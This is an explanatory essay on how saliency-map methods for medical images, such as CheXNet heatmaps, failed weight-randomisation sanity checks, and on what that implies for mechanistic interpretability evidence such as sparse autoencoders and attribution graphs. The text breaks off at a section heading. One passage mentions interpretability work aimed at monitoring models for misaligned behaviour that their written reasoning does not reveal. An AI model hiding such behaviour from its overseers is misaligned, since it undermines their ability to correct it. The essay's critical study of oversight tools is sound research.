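# What saliency map failures in medical imaging warn about mechanistic interpretability evidence

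## How saliency maps and circuit findings explain a model

A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each region of an input image by its supposed influence on a model's output. Radiology researchers use heatmaps to show which part of a scan lay behind an AI system's diagnosis. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar purpose. Its researchers study the internal workings of neural networks, mostly the large language models behind chatbots, and describe them as concepts and connections between concepts. Developers choose how to train a model, but the training process sets its millions or billions of numerical weights. Both fields exist because someone then has to work out what those weights compute.

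Medical researchers widely adopted heatmaps before anyone had checked whether they matched what the model computes, and many of the maps failed once people checked. In one well-known test, researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers, and some of the maps barely changed. AI developers now cite findings from inside their language models in safety reports. To judge whether this newer evidence could fail in the same ways, readers need to know how researchers produce each kind of explanation.

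### A heatmap for one chest X-ray

CheXNet is a neural network that takes a chest X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and estimates the probability of pneumonia. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained it on images from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal X-rays with disease labels extracted automatically from radiology reports. On 420 test images, the network scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, while four Stanford radiologists averaged 0.387.

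A probability alone gives a doctor nothing to inspect, so CheXNet also produces a heatmap. There are several ways to compute one. In the formulas below, $S_c(x)$ is the score the network assigns to class $c$ (here pneumonia) for image $x$.

The simplest recipe is the gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed for ordinary photographs:

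$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

It measures how sharply the score would respond to a very small change in pixel $i$. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would be that pixel's importance. Close to any one image, a weighted sum approximates a deep network, though not overall, and the gradient gives the weights. Taking the absolute value discards the sign. Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning* that the map therefore does not distinguish a pixel that supports the diagnosis from one that counts against it.

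A gradient map shows only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns $x$ zero importance, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen when a network's pneumonia score has levelled off, because making the shadow on the lung slightly denser doesn't change the score and the shadow therefore doesn't appear on the map.

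Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients measures how much of the change in score between the baseline and the real image each pixel accounts for. The pixel scores sum exactly to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, and in the one-variable example $x$ now gets the full credit of 1. But someone has to choose the baseline. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline even if the network relies on it. Air in a chest X-ray is close to black, so a black baseline can hide the pocket of air around a collapsed lung, which a radiologist would want to see on the map.

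Grad-CAM starts from a later stage of the network. A convolutional network such as CheXNet turns the image into a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weighted each feature map $A^k$ in the last such layer by the average gradient of the score with respect to its $Z$ cells, and then summed the maps:

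$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM measures which areas of the grid contain patterns that push the score up, and the ReLU discards areas with a negative total. The resulting map is coarse. In two of the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper, the grid was 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels on a 224-pixel image. CheXNet's own heatmaps come from an earlier version of the method, class activation mapping, which takes the weights directly from the network's final layer. For a network built like CheXNet, the two methods give the same map, apart from the ReLU.

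None of these maps is the single correct one, and there may not be one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many solutions exist, because there are as many unknowns as input values and only one prediction. A map of a 224-by-224 image, for example, has 50,176 pixel scores to explain one number. Researchers narrow the choice with rules that a good map should obey, such as the summing rule above. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach because they could not think of an experiment that would show whether a fault lay in the map or in the model.

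### A circuit for one sentence

In a much-cited example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the model first identifies the state as Texas and then recalls its capital, or has memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

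A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Many of these numbers belong to individual neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to represent one concept each.

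The common instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. Researchers train it to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b), \qquad h \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}f$$

The output $f$ is a list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, computed from the activations. Training penalises poor reconstruction of the activations and the use of many features at once. Training does not name the features, so people or other AI models attach labels such as "Texas" afterwards, by reading the passages on which each feature is most active.

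For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of the model's neuron layers. Substituting the transcoder for those layers yields a "replacement model" that is easier to read but imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model reproduced the original's next token on 50% of varied prompts, after they excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. For any one prompt, they then add correction terms so that the outputs match exactly, but they state that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms.

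An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected replacement model at work on a single prompt. A prompt and an output token go in. Out comes a set of nodes (features, input tokens and correction terms) joined by weighted arrows. The weight of the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the gradient of the target's input with respect to it. For this calculation the researchers freeze the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens. Value times gradient is also one of the standard saliency recipes. The attribution graph applies it between one internal feature and the next, where a heatmap applies it between pixels and a diagnosis.

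A raw graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so software prunes it and researchers then group related features by hand. The result is a circuit, a set of connected internal components said to carry out a particular behaviour. In the Dallas circuit, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Other arrows go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing "Texas".

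Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe a feature circuit as made up of the features causally responsible for an output. Causal responsibility calls for experiments, and researchers have several simple tools for experimenting on activations or reading them:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from many prompts, with a label for each (say, whether the city is in Texas) | A simple classifier that reads the property from new activations |
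| Steering | A running model and a direction to add to its activations or subtract from them | The model's changed behaviour |
| Ablation | A running model and an internal activation to remove | The output without that activation |
| Patching | Two runs, and an activation to copy from one into the other | The output of the second run with the borrowed activation |

Lindsey and colleagues set groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a stronger intervention than plain ablation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give completions that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the features that represented California, and activated them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features.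 The model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that something in the model represents "the state in question".

A probe gives weaker evidence. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations. If a probe can read "Texas" from the activations, they contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Work in 2026 has questioned the case for training dictionaries of features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled image network and that most neurons are legible as they stand. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the computation, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.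 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through raw neurons without a dictionary and, on the same city-to-capital task, found small sets of neurons that handle the step from city to state. In contrast, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that the number of neurons a model needs per token grows with size, roughly twentyfold between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. If those who favor raw neurons are right, circuit researchers can drop the replacement model and its errors, but they would still have to label the neurons and decide which ones to leave out.

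### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two and that doing so is dangerous. It gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of how the model reached it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

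The CheXNet paper shows how easily this happens. Its section on interpretation gives the formula for the heatmaps and some examples, with captions by a practising radiologist. According to one caption, the model "correctly detects the airspace disease" in two lobes of the lungs. A radiologist can confirm that the highlighted lobes are diseased, but cannot tell from the picture whether that disease raised the model's score. The habit persists in *Machine learning and machine learned prediction in chest X-ray images*, a 2025 paper that favours the larger of two networks partly because its Grad-CAM maps highlight disease-relevant regions more clearly, "making it more logical from a human perspective".

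Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. They also reject testing whether the explanation helps people make better decisions. For example, a heatmap for a text classifier could highlight random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight misrepresented how the classifier made its prediction.

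They suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs, because any explanation simplifies and so will diverge from the model somewhere. Nobody has settled how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls it an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

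### Three uses of an explanation

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends largely on its purpose. A researcher looking for a model's faults can tolerate a poor one, because ruling out a false lead takes only an afternoon. Suppose a heatmap highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. The model may be using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. The researcher can test this by blanking out the marker and checking whether the prediction changes.

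Explaining a known fault is harder because several causes may fit, and the explanation has to identify the right one. But the explanation only has to hold for that case, and researchers can check it by removing the supposed cause. If the fault remains, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

The most demanding use of an explanation is to argue that a model has no faults. This is part of assurance, which means giving others evidence and arguments to justify their confidence that a system is safe for a stated use. The explanation has to cover inputs nobody has tried and mechanisms nobody has thought of, and there is no known fault to check it against. The strength of the argument depends on how often the method would miss a fault if there were one.

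Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and a method that never raises false alarms would catch it 25% of the time. A clean result then lowers that chance only to about 16%. If the method would catch it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. So a safety argument that rests on finding nothing is worth very little without an estimate of how often the method catches such mechanisms.

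Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction does not measure how often the method would detect dangerous mechanisms, but it gives little reason to expect a high detection rate. They concluded that in a safety case, a failure to find problems would support only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, present greater assurance as one of the field's potential benefits, while listing many problems that stand in the way.

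Practice has since moved towards the easier uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms. The team's safety work now focuses on monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that their written reasoning does not reveal, and on tracing the root causes of unwanted behaviour that has already occurred.

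### The case for the comparison, and against it

The two fields are worth comparing because both reduce a very complicated computation to something small that a person finds convincing. A heatmap compresses a 121-layer network into a coloured patch. The Dallas diagram compresses a graph that may have had millions of arrows into a few labelled boxes, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The reader already knows what a sensible answer looks like, such as a shadow on the lung or the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so an explanation that matches it will seem correct whether or not it is faithful to the model's computation.

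The argument against comparing circuit findings to saliency maps is that circuit researchers look inside the model and can intervene on what they find. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish methods like Grad-CAM, which address why a model made one particular decision, from mechanistic work, which addresses how it solves a whole class of problems.

Saliency methods and circuit analysis overlap. Grad-CAM also uses internal activations, from the last convolutional layer, and an attribution graph, like a heatmap, covers one input at a time. People who work with heatmaps can also intervene, by covering part of the image and watching how the score changes. But circuit researchers can change one intermediate step while leaving the input as it was, which a heatmap alone does not permit. In the Sacramento result, for example, the prompt still contained the word "Dallas".

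In *Beyond Explainability*, Bardia Khosravi, a radiology resident at Yale, accepts that saliency maps can be deeply misleading but argues that mechanistic interpretability "offers something saliency maps never could", a way to audit how models reason. His main example is a clinical prompt from Lindsey and colleagues. It describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and the model's task is to name one other symptom to ask about. Its answer is visual disturbances. The graph shows features for her pregnancy and symptoms feeding into features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt does not name. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder instead.

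For Khosravi this is "causal understanding, not mere correlation". He seems right about causation in this case, since the suppression changed the answer in a medically sensible direction, which no heatmap could have demonstrated. Claiming to audit how a model reasons goes much further. Lindsey and colleagues call the diagram a partial account, note that many other medical features were active at the same time, and warn against treating one brief case study as grounds to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert. In another of their clinical prompts, about a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model proposed asking about chest pain, an excellent question for telling heart failure from acute coronary disease. But they could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the two diagnoses against each other.

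## Saliency maps that stay the same when the model's weights are scrambled

A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, so a heatmap that explains what the network learned should change when someone replaces those weights with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two easy-to-run tests on this requirement, and several popular kinds of heatmap did badly on them.

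### How the tests work

The weight-randomisation test compares a trained network's heatmap for an image with its heatmap for the same image after the tester replaces the weights with random values. Adebayo and colleagues did this in three ways. They randomised every layer at once. They also started with the layer nearest the output and randomised one more layer at each stage until no trained weights remained. In the third version, they randomised each layer on its own while leaving the others intact. Randomising everything shows whether the heatmap depends on the weights at all, while the other two versions show which layers it depends on.

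The shuffled-label test instead reassigns the training labels at random, so that a picture of a seven may be labelled "two", and trains a new network of the same design on them. Large networks can memorise such labels, so Adebayo and colleagues could train each network until it got more than 95% of the training images right, although it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the heatmap looks the same whether the network learned from the random diagnoses or the true ones, it does not explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

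A model with a two-pixel input can illustrate what it means to pass or fail the test. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and let the image be a black pixel next to a bright one, $x = (0, 10)$. Suppose training produced the weights $(3, 1)$ and the test replaces them with $(-0.5, -2)$. The model's score then changes from 10 to −20.

| Map | Trained weights | Random weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (−0.5, −2) | Passes |
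| Edge detector | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | Fails |
| Gradient times input | (0, 10) | (0, −20) | Depends on how one compares the maps |

For a linear model, the gradient map is just the pair of weights, so new weights give a new map. Here the more important pixel switches from the first to the second. An edge detector uses only the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so its map doesn't change with the weights and it cannot pass the test. For a linear model with a black baseline, integrated gradients equals the gradient multiplied by the input. The new weights flip the sign of this map, but the black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. One common way to draw a heatmap is to drop the sign and rescale the maximum to 1, which turns both maps into (0, 1).

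### Which methods passed

Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a large network for classifying photographs, whose layers they randomised in 17 stages. They also used small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). To compare maps they used the following measures:

- Spearman rank correlation, which asks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. They computed it both with signed scores and with absolute values.
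- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 1, and images with no structure in common score 0.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of an image.

The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back from the output to the pixels, which makes the map look much cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map.

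Integrated gradients fell in between. With several blocks of Inception v3 randomised, a person could still make out the bird in its map. The rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. The same thing happened in the two-pixel model, where the input supplied the shape and the weights supplied only the sign and size. By SSIM, Grad-CAM was among the maps that changed least on Inception v3, along with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM counts as a pass and the other two as failures.

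Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed that multiplying by the input kept the maps similar after randomisation. When they left out this step, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps fell by almost half. With a text classifier, integrated gradients changed under randomisation even with the multiplication, because a word has no outline to carry over and the researchers sum the scores over all the numbers that represent it. The strength of an arrow in an attribution graph is also a value multiplied by a gradient, but the value is a feature's activity, which, unlike a pixel's brightness, depends on the model's weights.

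The original tests included one medical case, a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Adebayo and colleagues compared the network's guided backpropagation map with one drawn after giving it completely random weights, and the two were virtually indistinguishable. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the original code that kept guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. If the same code produced the bone X-ray maps, they overstate the similarity. In their own runs, though, Sixt and colleagues found that the maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, where the network distinguishes between classes.

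### Why guided backpropagation behaves like an edge detector

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a network that has learned nothing. Take a small patch of the image, $y$, and a layer of many random filters $w_i$. Each filter feeds the output through a random weight $V_i$. For this patch, the guided backpropagation map is proportional to

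$$\sum_i \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

The last factor is there because a ReLU passes a signal only from filters that point to the same side as the patch. Those filters point in many directions, but their sideways parts cancel when one adds them up. If the filter weights are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average of what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

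which points in the direction of the patch itself. Because guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients, the factor $\max(V_i, 0)$ is never negative, so these faint copies of the patch add up. Over all the patches, they give back approximately the input image. In a plain gradient map the factor is $V_i$, which is negative as often as it is positive. The copies cancel and leave noise.

The recovery works because each convolutional filter covers only a small patch, so a moderate number of random filters is enough. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

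Training changes the filters without making the map informative about the diagnosis or class. Filters in the first layer of a trained network typically respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map and the outlines remain. The outlines are the same whichever class the map is meant to explain. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

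Convolution produces some of this effect on its own. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single three-by-three filter and found that even its plain gradient map shows edges. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is constant in a uniform area but changes at an edge.

Other methods with modified backpropagation rules fail for a related reason. Sixt and colleagues examined eight families of them, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which medical researchers have used on brain scans. All but one, DeepLIFT, produced maps that did not depend on the later layers. Several of these methods pass only positive relevance backwards, which amounts to multiplying a chain of matrices without negative entries. Such a product approaches a matrix of the form $C = c\gamma^{T}$, and then for any vector $v$ arriving from the output,

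$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{T}v)$$

The result always points along $c$, and $v$ affects only its size or sign. Software rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so the choice of class no longer affects what the viewer sees. On one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

Sixt and colleagues also suggest why users had not noticed the problem. When a heatmap looks odd, it is easy to blame the network, and most test photographs contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They add that this may do little harm in some applications. Alzheimer's disease, for example, affects the whole brain, so a scan contains little conflicting evidence, and a map of local detail may be good enough.

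Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a more charitable reading in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They prove that the whole group of methods recovers the input in a random network with one hidden layer, under weaker assumptions than those of Nie and colleagues. In their view, the maps show which input information the network used, and the mistake was to read them as importance scores. They may be right about what the maps contain, but a doctor who wants to know why the network predicted pneumonia needs those scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a sanity-check failure.

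### The tests on chest X-rays

A team based at Massachusetts General Hospital, which included Julius Adebayo, repeated the work on medical images. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods; the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2021. They used two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images for detecting pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), and the other has 14,863 for detecting pneumonia. They set four criteria:

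- Localisation: the map must pick out the diseased area better than a crude rival, the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images. The rival is the same for every patient.
- Sensitivity to weights: once every layer is random, the SSIM between the old map and the new one must fall below the average SSIM between maps of different patients.
- Repeatability: two networks of the same design, trained separately, must give maps with an SSIM above 0.5.
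- Reproducibility: two networks of different designs must do the same.

The table shows on which of the two collections each method met each criterion.

| Method | Localisation | Sensitivity to weights | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
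| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |

No method met all four criteria on either collection. (SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, and XRAI scores whole regions instead of single pixels.)

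Arun and colleagues measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and the scores were low. The eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224 on pneumothorax, compared with 0.142 for the average outline and 0.404 for a U-Net, a network trained specifically to outline the air. On pneumonia they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.465 for the average box and 0.596 for RetinaNet, a network trained to draw boxes. SmoothGrad and its integrated-gradients version located pneumonia better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

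However, a faithful saliency map can still score poorly on localisation. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube implies a pneumothorax, and that much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area. If the network relies on the tube, a faithful map will highlight it and get a lower score.

Of the eight methods, XRAI located disease best and gave the most repeatable maps, so a radiologist comparing them by eye might well have chosen it. Yet it failed the weight test on both collections. On pneumothorax, its maps from the trained and random networks had an SSIM of 0.814, while its maps of different patients averaged only 0.631. Two separately trained networks have different weights, so a method that does not depend on the weights, such as an edge detector, would score a perfect 1 for repeatability. Repeatability therefore counts in a method's favour only if the method has already passed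 the weight test.

Guided backpropagation passed, but its SSIM stayed above the threshold at every stage until the final one, which randomized the layer nearest the image. One would expect this of a method that depends mainly on the early, edge-detecting layers, so the pass only seems to contradict the earlier results.

Some of these results were also close to the threshold. On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation passed with an SSIM of 0.355, below its threshold of 0.359, and Grad-CAM passed with 0.430, below 0.435. The plain gradient failed with 0.250, above 0.239. Each threshold is an average over only 50 pairs of maps, so another random draw could have reversed the two passes.

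The result also depends on how the maps are compared. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a shorter study of the pneumonia images by much of the same team, compared maps by rank correlation and by their overlap with the boxes around the disease. Grad-CAM maps changed most, both when the weights were randomised and when the labels were shuffled. Maps from the plain gradient and smoothed integrated gradients did not change significantly. Both of those methods passed on the same collection in the larger study, which used SSIM.

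*Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2023) applied the four criteria to six methods, using 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands. Again, no method met all four. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and smoothed integrated gradients passed the weight test. Integrated gradients had failed that test on both chest collections, while Grad-CAM, which had passed on both, failed here. A hospital therefore could not safely take a method's pass on one task as evidence that it would pass on another.

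### The dispute over the tests

One possible reason the results vary so much is that they depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A good map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may respond to the digit too because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps can then match even if the saliency method is sound.

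They built tasks in which a faithful map for a trained network should look different from the map for a random one. In one task, a network sees two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and has to name the object that belongs to a particular group. If that object is the espresso, a faithful map should leave out the baboon. Guided backpropagation left it out for the trained network but highlighted both photographs for a random network. It also passed a test in which the network had to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

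Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. They are right that a failure means little unless the trained and random networks should produce different maps. This weakens the results on digits, and perhaps the bone-age result, since those images show mostly bones. It matters less for pneumonia, because a good map of a chest X-ray should mostly leave out the ribs, heart and healthy lung. Their evidence, which consists of example maps, also does not answer the finding that guided backpropagation hardly depends on the later layers. They designed their tasks so that training would change the early layers, which the method does depend on.

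The design of the network matters too. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tried four methods on each of three networks that find objects in photographs. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 and badly on Faster R-CNN. This is because EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has no negative gradients to remove and produces an ordinary gradient map. On Faster R-CNN, the maps made after the weights were randomised showed a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM.

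Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the randomisation test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first ranked methods by a different test, which blurs the regions that a map scores highest and measures how far the network's prediction falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order under randomisation. Several of the researchers had a stake in this result because they had helped to invent LRP, but their two explanations do not depend on their impartiality.

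One concerns noise. For the same patch in two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a score $m$, which compares their average brightness, by a second score, which compares their patterns:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = m\cdot\frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here $k$ is a small constant, var is the variance within the patch, and cov is the covariance, which is high when both maps are bright and dark in the same places. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance and the SSIM are both about zero, which the test counts as a perfect result. Gradients in ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so the test unfairly favours gradient maps. The thresholds that Arun and colleagues used partly correct for this, because each method had to beat its own average similarity between patients, which is also low for a noisy method.

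The other explanation is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Those layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and the strong responses tend to dominate the random layers above them. If there are equal numbers of strong and weak channels and the strong ones are ten times as active, a theorem proved by Binder and colleagues implies that the weak channels have only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a given unit. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map ought to have stayed similar too. This objection applies to the partial stages of the test and has much less force once every layer is random.

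Binder and colleagues accept that new weights should produce a new explanation, but they recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass. The chest and arm X-ray results seem to support this advice, since some verdicts depended on small differences in SSIM and others reversed when the measure changed.

### What a pass establishes

A saliency method can pass both tests and still highlight the wrong pixels, because passing shows only that its maps depend on the weights in some way. For example, a method could feed the network's weights into a random-number generator and display the output as a heatmap. Any change to the weights would produce different noise, so the method would pass both tests with nearly perfect scores but explain nothing.

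A failure can be more informative than a pass. If the trained network relies on only part of the image, but its map looks the same as a random network's, the map cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues intended the tests to rule out such methods before anyone uses them.

Passing the scrambling test also doesn't show whether the model's reasons are medically sound. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, found that researchers frequently choose Grad-CAM and a variant of it because the maps are easy to visualise. It warns that heatmaps can be unstable and sensitive to how researchers prepare the images, and that they may highlight regions that correlate with the label but aren't valid evidence of disease. A heatmap that highlights such regions may still be faithful, since a faithful map should highlight any shortcut the network relies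 on.

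## Language-model features found in networks that were never trained

Researchers can also apply the weight-randomisation test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by randomising a language model's weights, training an SAE on the random model's activations, and checking whether its features look less meaningful. When Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this, the features looked about as meaningful as those from the trained model, at least by commonly used scores. Their random networks are null models, systems that are known to lack the mechanism in question and are analysed in the same way for comparison. For example, a network that has never learned from text has no learned concept of a state capital, so a score that indicates it has one is measuring something else.

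### How a language model grades a feature

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, far too many for people to read. Researchers therefore use other language models to label the features and grade the labels, a procedure known as automatic interpretability. Heap and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters for both jobs:

1. Llama read the passages on which a feature was most active and wrote a label, such as "the color 'black'".
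2. Llama then saw passages with certain tokens marked. In some passages the marked tokens had activated the feature, and in others they had not. Llama had to use the label to tell which passages had the right tokens marked.

This grading task is called fuzzing. In an alternative called detection, the grader decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. The score is AUROC, the chance that the grader rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect label scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

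A high score means the label predicts where the feature is active. It does not show that the model uses the feature, because the score does not measure the feature's effect on the model's output.

### Random networks score as well as trained ones

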